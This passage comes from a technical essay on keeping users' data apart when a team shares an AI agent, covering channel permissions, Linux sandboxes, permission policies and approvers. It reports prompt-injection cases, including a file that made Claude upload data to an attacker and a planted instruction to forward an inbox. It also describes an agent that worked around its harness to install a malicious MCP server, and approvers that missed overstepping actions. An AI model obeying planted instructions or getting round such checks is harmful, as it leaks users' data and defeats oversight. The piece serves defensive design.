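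Anthropic supplies some of the best evidence for the critics. It warns that a bundle on a public channel gives its access to anyone who joins, so access effectively depends on the rules for joining. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, so renaming a channel can change what Claude can reach there. A company that lets ordinary employees rename channels may not realize that this also lets them change access to its data.

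Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* accepts the argument for a separate agent identity but objects to how Claude Tag uses it. Curity, which sells access-control software, says that a check on the channel is too coarse because it doesn't determine whether a person should be able to make a particular request. The agent's accounts also keep their access between tasks. In a channel, the service never receives the user's identity together with the agent's, so it can't apply rules based on who asked. A delegated token identifying both the user and the agent would let the revenue database deny Bob's request.

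Dern, Tenable and Curity base their argument on the product's design, and none of them reports a company that lost data this way. Enough of the design is public to support the argument without such a report. How often the problem matters depends on how many channels include people with different clearances, and nobody gives a figure for that.

### Narrower channels and fewer people who may ask

Anthropic's main reply is that administrators can scope each channel to its least-privileged member. If $P_m$ is what member $m$ may do directly, the channel's permissions should satisfy:

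$$P_{\text{channel}}\subseteq\bigcap_{m\,\in\,\text{members}}P_m$$

The agent can then never do more for a member than that member could do alone, which avoids the repository problem. The drawback is that one new member can make most of the channel's tools unsuitable. If an intern joins a channel of senior engineers, either the agent loses access to production systems or the rule no longer holds. Anthropic describes this scoping as something administrators can do, so someone has to remember to redo it whenever the membership changes.

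Anthropic also says that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and reduce it later, but the same article recommends starting with a few channels and adding access one deliberate grant at a time. For sensitive data, only the cautious approach is compatible with limiting the agent to what the least-privileged member can access.

On the Enterprise plan, a company can also restrict who may ask Claude for help, based on their role. If an excluded member mentions Claude, that person gets a private refusal. Claude may read the person's replies in other people's threads as context but doesn't act on them. This would stop the marketer if her role excluded her. But according to Anthropic, the exclusion applies everywhere Claude works, so a company can't use it to let Bob ask questions in the engineering channel but not in the finance channel. Excluded members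 can still read Claude's answers.

Anthropic has since addressed part of Curity's complaint about standing credentials. Anthropic's federated agent access feature lets Claude identify itself to a company's systems with a short-lived signed token, so the company needn't store a credential with Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Connect a gateway*, the token specifies the organization and Claude's identity in one Slack channel, and the company's own gateway controls what that identity may do. But Bob and Alice's requests in the same channel come from the same identity, so the token alone isn't enough for the gateway to give them different permissions.

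The most direct answer is a check that Anthropic said in June it plans to add, which would let Claude act only when both the channel's profile and the requester's own permissions allow it. This is the intersection from the previous section, with the channel's access as the agent's ceiling, and it would stop both Bob and the marketer. It would also bring back the question of whose permissions count when Jordan and Sam steer the same task. For a scheduled job, someone would have to choose whose permissions to use or skip the check. Anthropic also plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

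Tenable describes these plans as optional additions to channel-based access. As of early December 2026, Anthropic still says that under the access an administrator gives a channel, what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

### Personal connectors come to channels

However, Anthropic has changed a different part of the design. In July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* said personal connectors applied only in direct messages, and a shared channel used only the service accounts an administrator had attached. By September 10, Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* described a feature that let people use their own connectors in a channel, which was open to a limited number of organizations. According to *Claude Tag*, a page on a personal website, Anthropic announced the feature on September 24. Anthropic now confirms the feature is on for every organization on the Team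 plan.

If Alice asks in a channel for something that needs her own account, the process works like this:

1. Claude shows Alice a prompt that nobody else can see. She can allow the use of her connectors, allow it with review of every result, or refuse.
2. If she agrees, Claude works with her permissions in a session that only she can open, and records its actions under her name.
3. With review, Claude holds every result until she approves it. Otherwise it holds only results that an automated check flags as sensitive.
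4. Claude posts the result in the channel, where everyone can read it.

Alice can save her choice so the prompt doesn't appear next time. Bob's requests never use her connectors, even in her thread, and neither does scheduled work. On the Enterprise plan an administrator can require review of every result, but no setting turns the feature off for a whole organization. To keep a service out of channels, an administrator has to restrict the connector itself.

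Personal connectors add permissions that the channel lacks, but they don't remove permissions that the requester lacks, as the check Anthropic promised in June would. Anthropic says Claude can still read and summarize a document that the channel's connector can open, even if the requester's own account can't open it, so the marketer's question would get the same answer as before.

The change also weakens the June argument about side doors, since personal credentials are now used in shared channels. Alice's protection depends on Claude attributing each request to the right person and not letting Bob's messages redirect her task. Anthropic says Bob's messages can't use her connectors, but on redirection it says only that Claude "is designed" to treat them as information instead of instructions. Using the requester's permissions is close to Mattermost's rule, and it suggests that choosing one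 person's permissions is more workable in a channel than the original argument implied. The case for a separate account remains strongest for unattended work and for tasks the team owns together.

### Bob's request in two channels

Suppose the administrator has attached a connection to the revenue database to Alice and Bob's channel. Bob asks for last quarter's total, and Claude queries the database under its service account and posts the figure in the thread. Nothing checks Bob's own permissions. The database's log shows only Claude's account, but an administrator can find out who asked from the Slack thread or from Claude Tag's audit log, which records who requested each task, according to the personal website's page *Claude Tag*.

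If that account can read only the table of totals, this may be what the company wants. Bob gets the one figure he is allowed to know, and a request for individual contracts fails because the account can't read them. But if the account can read the full sales table, Bob can also ask for the ten largest contracts and get them.

Suppose the administrator has limited the channel's access to what its least-privileged member can see. For revenue, that member is Bob, so the administrator has left the connection out. Claude can't get the figure for Bob, but Alice can't get it through the channel's accounts either. She can ask in a direct message or in a private finance channel that has its own connection. She can also let Claude use her personal connector in the team channel. The automated check looks for commercial information, so it may hold the total for her approval, but it doesn't compare Bob's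 access with hers. If she approves, Claude posts the figure where Bob can read it.

Under Centaur's design sketch, the agent falls back on the requester's access because this channel has no grant, so Bob's request fails, Alice's succeeds, and both of them see the answer. Under the rule that Paradigm announced for version 2.0, both requests fail, and Alice has to ask in a direct message.

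## The view that each user should have a separate environment

If one shell can't distinguish Bob's commands from Alice's, the company can give each of them a separate environment with its own shell, files, network access and credentials. Bob's commands then can't open Alice's saved report because his environment doesn't contain it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data, and OpenClaw's developers give much the same advice. Users who are allowed to see all the same things can share an environment.

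This view is about where the agent works, so a company can combine it with impersonation, delegation or an account for the agent. Running Bob's commands under Bob's operating-system account lets the agent open every file that Bob can, whereas a separate environment can leave out the files the agent doesn't need.

### The shared accounts of science gateways

Supercomputer centers had a similar problem long before AI agents. A science gateway is a website through which researchers run programs on a supercomputer without having their own accounts there. *TeraGrid Science Gateway AAAA Model* (Basney, Welch and Wilkins-Diehr, 2010) describes how this worked on TeraGrid, a US network of research computers. Each user logged in to the gateway, which logged in to the supercomputer with its own credential. Every job ran under a single Unix "community account" that all the gateway's users shared.

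The supercomputer couldn't distinguish between users, so its operators couldn't count them for the government agency that paid for it. If one user caused trouble, the operators could only shut out the whole gateway. TeraGrid later had gateways create a temporary certificate containing the user's identifier for each session. The supercomputer could log the identifier and, with some software, refuse that user's jobs. But accepted jobs still ran under the community account, so the identifier didn't separate users' files.

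Basney and colleagues had thought it essential to be able to block individual users, but they never needed to. The few security incidents affected whole gateways, and the original shared account worked surprisingly well. This is some evidence against separating users at all. But most of these gateways were websites that could start only a few approved programs. Some also tried giving users command-line access to the shared account, which made it significantly harder to secure. A shared agent with a shell is much closer to the gateways with command-line access.

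In *Using dynamic accounts to enable access to advanced resources through science gateways*, Papka, Insley and Leggett (2009) noted that community accounts could make it hard to keep users' data apart. They investigated automatically giving each gateway user a separate account. *Request Science Gateway Community Accounts*, from ACCESS, the current US program for research computing, still describes a single account for all of a gateway's users.

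### Accounts, containers, virtual machines and hosts

A company can separate Alice and Bob in several ways. The start-up times below are rough figures from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which benchmarked only Docker and the sandbox it presents.

| Unit | What Alice and Bob still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system account | The kernel, the network and every file that all accounts can read | Almost no delay |
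| Container | The kernel | About 300 milliseconds to start with Docker |
| Virtual machine | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines on it | About 100 milliseconds with Firecracker, plus memory for a second kernel |
| Separate host | Only the services that both machines can reach | A machine for each person |

A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but those programs share a kernel with everything else on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects all of them. A product called gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. Some programs run more slowly with gVisor or are incompatible with it.

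A virtual machine has its own kernel. *Tracekit Box* describes giving every job a new virtual machine using Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running them. Full virtual machines can cause more trouble. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's desktop agent Cowork originally ran entirely inside one, and any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine.

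These units differ in how hard they are to break out of, but a strong barrier doesn't help if the operator puts something inside that the user shouldn't be able to access. If Bob's virtual machine includes a folder that contains Alice's report, he can read the report without breaking out.

### How Linux restricts a process

**File ownership** is the oldest mechanism. Each file has an owner, a group and separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. These permissions keep `bob` out of Alice's private files, but they don't restrict network access.

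**Namespaces** give a process its own view of part of the system, such as its directories, network connections or list of running processes. If Bob's view doesn't include Alice's directory, its path doesn't exist for his commands. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up such a view and then runs a command in it, without needing administrator rights. A simplified example is:

`bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 --bind /work/bob /work --unshare-net bash`

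This starts a shell with no outside network connection. The shell can read the system's programs in `/usr` and can read and change Bob's folder, which appears as `/work`. Alice's folder isn't in the list, so it doesn't appear there.

**Landlock** lets a process give up some of its own rights to use files and the network. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes the procedure:

1. The process lists the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as reading files or opening connections.
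2. It adds exceptions, for instance that it may read `/usr` and connect to port 443, the usual port for secure websites.
3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges by running programs such as `sudo`.
4. It applies the rules, and the kernel then denies every listed kind of action that has no exception.

The process can add more restrictions later but can't remove any, and all the processes it starts inherit them. So if a harness applies the rules just before it starts Bob's shell, they also cover any script the shell runs and any program the script starts. Landlock never grants access, so Bob's command can open a file only if both Landlock and the ordinary file permissions allow it.

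Landlock's network rules specify ports, not hosts, so permission to connect to port 443 covers nearly every website. Landlock also doesn't close files that were already open. If a harness opened Alice's report earlier and let Bob's shell inherit the open file, the shell could still read it.

**Seccomp** filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel to do anything outside their own memory, such as opening a file or starting a process. It can block all requests of one kind, such as those to attach a new disk. But *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) notes that a filter can't read the file name in a request to open a file. It therefore can't allow Bob's folder and block Alice's, which is why sandboxes often combine seccomp with Landlock or namespaces.

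### Coding agents on macOS and Windows

On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had nothing that suited Codex. The Windows app sandbox works best for programs whose needs are known in advance. The disposable virtual machine was too isolated from the developer's own files and tools, and it isn't available on the Home edition.

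OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. It created an artificial identity that may write only to the project's folder and a few others the user chooses. It then ran each command under a restricted token, which makes Windows allow a write only if both the user and one of the identities listed in the token have permission.

Blocking network access was harder. The first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them. Windows Firewall could block the traffic, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's own programs while both ran under one account. A kernel has the same problem when every user's commands run as `agent`. OpenAI solved the firewall problem by having Codex create two extra accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks traffic from the first. But these accounts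 separate commands only by network access, so Alice's and Bob's offline commands would run under the same account.

These products' defaults also suit a single developer. Wiesen writes that Codex can read files almost anywhere by default, and Anthropic describes a similar rule for Claude Code, whose sandbox restricts writing and network access much more than reading. This protects a developer's machine from damage, but on a shared machine it could let Bob's commands read Alice's report, so the operator has to restrict reading as well.

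The operator also needs to check which tools the sandbox covers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover its built-in tools or MCP servers, which are covered only if the operator runs the whole program inside a sandbox. Otherwise, the sandbox might stop a shell command from printing Alice's report but still let the agent's file-reading tool open it.

### Sandlock

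An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a third of a second for each new container soon becomes noticeable. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a Linux sandbox that starts faster and doesn't need administrator rights or a container image.

Sandlock divides its rules into two groups. If a rule doesn't depend on what the command does, such as which folders it may read, Sandlock hands it to Landlock or seccomp before the command starts. For other rules, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The supervisor decides, among other things:

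- whether a connection goes to an approved host, which Landlock can't check
- whether a web request uses an approved method, host and path
- whether a new program may start, using a function that the operator can write
- whether the command has started too many processes or requested too much memory
- whether to save changes to files directly or hold them for someone to accept or discard.

A hostile program might give the supervisor a harmless address and then change it before the connection opens. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the connection itself. The supervisor can check the URL path of encrypted web traffic only if the program trusts a certificate that belongs to the sandbox.

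In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long overall. The database program Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox. The supervisor increased the round-trip time of very small network messages from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters for an agent that waits much longer for each reply from its model.

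Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock blocked and allowed what it should, and all ten passed. This shows that the rules work in ordinary cases, but the checks were not a serious attempt to break out. They designed Sandlock for a developer's own workstation and recommend small virtual machines when hostile users share a computer.

The most useful feature of a sandbox for a shared agent may be the ability to discard changes. If Alice's command leaves a report or a saved login there, the harness can delete it before running anything for Bob. But the harness can't take back a message the command has already sent over the network.

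### Landlock and seccomp in three astrophysics programs

Brandt and colleagues studied a different use of the same Linux features. Science gateways accept input files from people their operators barely know and pass the files to large programs written by scientists rather than security specialists. A malicious file could exploit a bug and take control of the program. The researchers wanted to limit the damage without auditing all the code.

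They tried this with the Einstein Toolkit, which they used to simulate a neutron star; Octo-Tiger, which simulates stars such as white dwarfs; and FUKA, which calculates starting conditions for pairs of neutron stars. These programs spread their work over many processes and need to open network connections when they start, so the researchers had each program apply its restrictions after connecting but before reading the user's file. In their first tests on simple programs, applying the restrictions before connecting stopped the programs from running. The Einstein Toolkit needed only one extra line of code to call Landlock.

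In one comparison of virtual machines, namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and SELinux (an older Linux system that administrators configure), only Landlock and seccomp together met all six criteria. These included speed, fine control over files and whether a program could turn the restrictions on while running. An agent's harness can set up a sandbox before it starts Bob's shell, so it doesn't need to turn restrictions on in a running program. Namespaces and virtual machines are therefore better choices for agents than this comparison suggests.

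The researchers then tried to get around Landlock. They couldn't list a forbidden directory, and copying `sudo` into a permitted one didn't help. They could open a new shell from inside a text editor, but it had the same restrictions. However, they found that someone could learn whether a file existed in a forbidden directory by guessing its name. A name such as `layoffs_january.csv` could reveal a lot by itself, so it is useful to also hide Alice's directory with a namespace.

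Landlock also didn't restrict UDP, one of the two main ways to send data over the internet, so the researchers used seccomp to block it. Salaün's June 2026 documentation describes newer Landlock rules for UDP. The restrictions didn't measurably slow programs, and an Octo-Tiger simulation took about 92 seconds with or without Landlock.

The researchers built a working gateway for FUKA that has no user login. Landlock and seccomp restrict its internet-facing part, but the researchers couldn't restrict the part that starts jobs in the time they had, because the job scheduler needed too many permissions. The gateway's public interface lists every job and lets people download the results. This may be fine for open astrophysics, but a visitor can read someone else's results even when every sandbox works as designed.

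### Who chooses the sandbox's settings

A sandbox limits what a process can reach. It becomes a per-user control only when trusted code outside the model authenticates the requester and uses that identity to choose the sandbox's files, network rules and credentials. For Bob's message in the team channel, this could work as follows:

1. The chat service tells the harness which account posted the message.
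2. The harness looks up that account in a list of settings that the model can't change.
3. It starts Bob's sandbox with those settings, or resumes one that only Bob uses.
4. It runs the model's commands there and returns the output.

The shell tool shouldn't have an argument for the user's name, because the model could then write `alice` while working for Bob. The settings for the two of them might be:

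| Setting | Alice's sandbox | Bob's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/repo` | The code, read only | The code, read only |
| `/work/private` | Alice's folder, including the revenue report | Bob's folder |
| `/work/team` | Shared documents, read only | Shared documents, read only |
| Ticket system | Allowed, with Alice's access | Allowed, with Bob's access |
| Revenue database | Allowed, with Alice's access | Blocked |
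| All other addresses | Blocked | Blocked |

Bob asks for last quarter's revenue. The ticket system denies access to the finance ticket, as before. The model tries `psql`, but the sandbox blocks the connection and contains no database password. The model searches the disk but doesn't find Alice's report. The harness can let the model try any command without predicting what it will do. Bob's shell can also stay open between messages, because nothing from Alice's work enters it.

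NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, has most of the necessary parts. It combines Landlock, seccomp and a network namespace with a proxy that checks outgoing connections, and each developer can have a sandbox with its own policy. If user login is configured, a gateway outside the sandboxes validates the user's token on every request. But NVIDIA's *Manage Workspaces and Access* warns that a local gateway without configured roles treats everyone who logs in as an administrator, so Bob gets the same permissions as Alice even though the gateway can identify Bob.

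OpenShell can also widen a sandbox's network access while the sandbox is running. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that an operator's approval of a new address lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. If Alice and Bob shared a sandbox, an address approved for Alice's work would remain available for Bob's.

### Objections

People most often share an agent because they want to work on something together. If Jordan's draft is in one sandbox and Sam's vendor quotes are in another, the agent can't easily combine them. A shared folder partly solves this, but anything the agent writes there becomes available to everyone with access to the folder. It is safer to make the folder read-only, as in the table, and have the harness add a file only after its owner approves. A team whose members have the same permissions could share a whole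 sandbox, though someone would have to check that the permissions still match whenever a person joined, as with Claude Tag's channels.

Separate sandboxes also don't keep users' data apart in a shared conversation. If Alice gets a revenue total in the team channel, that total is still in the model's context when Bob asks his next question.

Another objection is that code in a sandbox with a broad credential can still do everything that credential permits. If Bob's sandbox could reach the ticket system with an administrator's token, he could read the finance tickets without opening any forbidden files. OpenAI warns that code in an environment can read any secret placed there, and recommends having a program outside the environment add credentials to approved requests. Even then, the program must add only credentials that Bob is allowed to use.

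Data can also leak through approved addresses. Anthropic describes a case in which Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now also requires these requests to carry the session's own token. Data could leak between two users' sandboxes in a similar way if both can write to the same outside service.

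The last objection is that containers share a kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let Bob's commands reach Alice's files. Brandt and colleagues mention two such bugs from 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, which Landlock couldn't stop attackers from exploiting. Containers are probably enough for colleagues who run familiar programs, since Bob is unlikely to attack his employer's kernel to learn a revenue figure. If the users are customers of competing companies, or the agent often runs code from strangers, a virtual machine for each person is worth the extra overhead.

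Configuration mistakes may be more common than kernel attacks. Brandt and colleagues attribute many real sandbox failures to bad policies, such as allowing writes to a folder from which trusted programs load code. Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and its virtual machines dependable, but its homemade network filter failed. In a shared agent, the code that chooses each person's settings is also likely to be homemade. An operator should test it by sending requests as Bob and trying to open Alice's files, and repeat the test whenever the settings change.

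## Can a command be judged before it runs?

Separate environments make it harder for a team to work together, and somebody has to maintain them. The team would need them much less if the harness could check each command before running it and block the ones Bob isn't allowed to run. Alice and Bob could then share one shell and one account, because Bob's commands would never reach Alice's data.

Developers usually try to do this with a permission policy, a set of rules that allow a proposed command or tool call, deny it, or hold it until someone approves it.

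### A policy for Bob

Docker's *Permissions* documents the rules in the company's own software for running agents. Each rule is a pattern that names a tool and may also specify its arguments, with an asterisk standing for any text. A policy for Bob might look like this:

```yaml
permissions:
  allow:
    - "get_ticket"
    - "shell:cmd=git status"
    - "shell:cmd=npm test"
  ask:
    - "shell:cmd=git push*"
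  deny:
    - "get_revenue"
    - "shell:cmd=psql*"
```

The software checks the deny rules first, then the allow rules, then the ask rules. If Bob's request leads to a `get_revenue` call, the software blocks the call and returns an error to the model. A `get_ticket` call runs at once, and so does `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. If the model tries `git push`, which uploads code changes, Bob has to confirm it.

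Many commands match no rule at all, for example `python report.py`. The session's safety mode then decides:

- `strict` asks about every call.
- `balanced` runs commands from a built-in safe list, such as `ls`, and asks about the rest.
- `restricted` also runs the safe ones, but denies the rest without asking.
- `autonomous` runs everything.

Because of the order in which rules are checked, an ask rule may not produce a prompt. Suppose an administrator allows `git*` and adds an ask rule for `git push*`, expecting a prompt before each upload. The allow rule matches first, so the upload runs without one. If the user has chosen any safety mode except `strict`, that mode also overrides ask rules in the agent's file. In `autonomous` mode, Bob's `git push` would run without confirmation. Deny rules are more dependable, because no allow rule or safety mode overrides them.

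Docker's patterns match tools and arguments, not people, so the harness has to choose the right policy for each requester. As with separate sandboxes, it should base that choice on the account that posted the message and never on text that the model wrote, because someone can write in a document that Alice approved something, and the model may repeat the claim in a tool call.

The simplest setup is to give Alice and Bob separate sessions with separate policy files, because Docker's software combines the rules at startup. Other programs can change a running session's safety mode, so the operator should make sure that shell commands can't change it.

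### The same text with different effects

These rules suit typed tools. If a tool takes a repository name, that name refers to the same repository no matter who wrote the request, so a rule can check it against a list of repositories Bob may read.

`npm test` has no such fixed meaning. It makes npm look in the project's files for the test script and run whatever is there. Suppose Bob asks the agent to fix a page that displays quarterly revenue. The agent adds a test that compares the page with the sales table, and the test connects to the database using a password it finds in the environment. The harness receives the same `npm test` that it allowed yesterday, and the rule against `psql` doesn't apply because no command starts with `psql`. Nobody has tried to get around the policy, but the test's output may now contain the revenue figure.

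The operator could deny every command that runs project code, but a coding agent that can't run tests isn't much use. The harness could inspect the files first, but they may call other programs or download more code. There is also a theoretical limit, since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do. A checker that refuses every uncertain case will block a lot of ordinary work.

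People have also deliberately evaded text filters on commands. Docker warns against relying on its permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents and recommends a sandbox instead.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) presents SHarD, a harness with a kernel-enforced sandbox and rules that block two deletion commands. SHarD passed every test of both controls, while the same harness without them scored 67% on the sandbox tests and 50% on the command-rule tests. The tests only checked that each control worked at all. Gore states that a determined agent can get around the command rules and that, unlike the sandbox, they don't provide a structurally enforced boundary.

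An incident during the tests shows how hard it is to predict what needs a rule. Gore asked the agent, running without the added controls, to install a malicious MCP server. Its harness didn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. An operator writing rules for the first harness would be unlikely to anticipate this. A sandbox could have kept the agent out of Claude Code's folder.

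Users also write rules that permit almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

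Typed tools don't fully solve the problem, because a tool's behavior can change while its name and arguments stay the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. They propose "effect contracts", which would list what each operation may read, send and change, so that the harness could compare those effects with the policy. If a contract leaves out an effect, the check will miss it.

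### Progent

Docker's rules stay the same whatever the agent is working on. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new policy for each task and revises it as the work proceeds.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers or check whether a value is on a list or matches a text pattern. Each rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an explanation to the model. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

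A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool call. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies the new policy $P'$ automatically only if:

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

In other words, the new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. Otherwise, someone or something has to approve the change. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email:

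1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. The solver finds that these allow more than before, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it immediately.
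4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. Even if the message fools the model into proposing such a rule, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of tasks with planted instructions like this one. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as much of their ordinary work with Progent as they did without it.

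In these experiments, Progent automatically approved every expansion, so the solver blocked nothing and the results mostly measure how well the model wrote the rules. The first policy, without later updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve an attacker's address, and real reviewers may be less careful.

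An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that a model writing them must correctly filter out hostile instructions. The solver answers the second objection well, provided someone reads the expansions.

Progent is also limited for a shared agent because it assumes that the user's own request is harmless and writes the policy to fit it. If Bob asks for last quarter's revenue, a policy that fits his request will allow the agent to read it. The operator can prevent this with a generic policy, a fixed set of rules that Progent checks first and that no task can override. A rule against `get_revenue` would belong in a generic policy that the harness selects for Bob.

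The other limit is the shell. AgentDojo's tools have names and typed arguments, so an attack usually needs a different tool or a different recipient. A Progent rule for a shell can examine only the command's text, and the text of `npm test` is the same whatever the test script does. If Progent is installed between the agent and its MCP servers, it can't check the agent's built-in tools.

### How carefully people approve

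If rules don't settle whether a command may run, the harness can ask a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's August article reports 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic also tested this more directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

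Anthropic was arguing for making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less at stake than a real developer would. That could explain some of the low overall rate, but it doesn't as easily explain why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve but only 3% of the individual prompts. A harness might therefore do better to ask Bob to approve a whole plan than 40 separate commands, although the agent may later run commands that depart from the plan.

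### How accurately models approve

Auto mode uses a language model as the approver. Before a risky call runs, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Anthropic measured these errors:

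| Test set | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

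Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher rates. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and canceling jobs. The agents' built-in approvers allowed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized.

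These numbers don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were deliberately vague. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only the user's own, so no approver could know that rule. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted owner, component and environment, the approvers missed 8–26% of the same actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked less of the permitted work.

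Switching to a stronger approver model did not replace the need for that sentence. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second check, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

Once the rules were stated, approvers caught more forbidden cancellations if they could also read the results of earlier tool calls. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Approvers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read such results and 4% when they could. Anthropic says its approver rarely needs tool results, but an approver that has to tell Alice's jobs from Bob's probably does. Giving it those results would also expose it to any hostile instructions they contain.

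An approver may interpret the rule correctly and still not apply it. In one run, Codex's approver allowed 16 of the 76 actions it rated as poorly authorized, mostly because it judged their effects small or reversible. Reading the revenue total does no damage to the database, so an approver that weighs damage could easily allow it despite the rule.

For a shared agent, the main problem is that a user can authorize an action without being allowed to take it. Anthropic's model checks only for authorization, and Bob did ask for the revenue figure. The approver can't tell whether he may have it unless the harness supplies his identity and permissions. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should state them explicitly. However, they wrote their statements from the answer key, so they didn't test what happens when the stated permissions are incomplete or out of date.

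*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that did receive the permissions. It used 1,215 requests governed by rules written for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that calculate access decisions. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 99.1% of the requests correctly. It wrongly approved one, which let a user named Bob open a folder because he owned a document inside it. A smaller model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

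Adding a second model as another reviewer didn't help much, because it stopped the best model's one wrong approval but also rejected 171 legitimate requests. The correct answers came from OpenFGA and Cedar, so an operator who already has rules in either system can get an exact decision without asking a model.

### Who should approve in a shared session

When Alice and Bob share a session, the software also needs a rule for whose answer to a prompt counts. In Docker's software, the person answering a prompt can switch the whole session to `autonomous` with a single key. This is convenient for one developer, but in a team session it could let Bob remove the prompts from Alice's work as well.

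Mattermost lets only the person who triggered the agent approve a call. This stops Bob from approving the use of Alice's credentials, but when Bob makes a request himself, his approval can't establish that he is entitled to what he asked for.

Only Bob can confirm that the agent has understood him, but someone responsible for the revenue data must decide whether he can have it. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from a decision that expands its permissions. The agent can use a staff directory to work out which Alice the user meant, but it can't treat a document's instruction to copy in Bob as permission to do so. Alice's "yes" in the channel should therefore count only if the company has authorized her to share revenue figures.

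### Google's Beyond Zero and its critics

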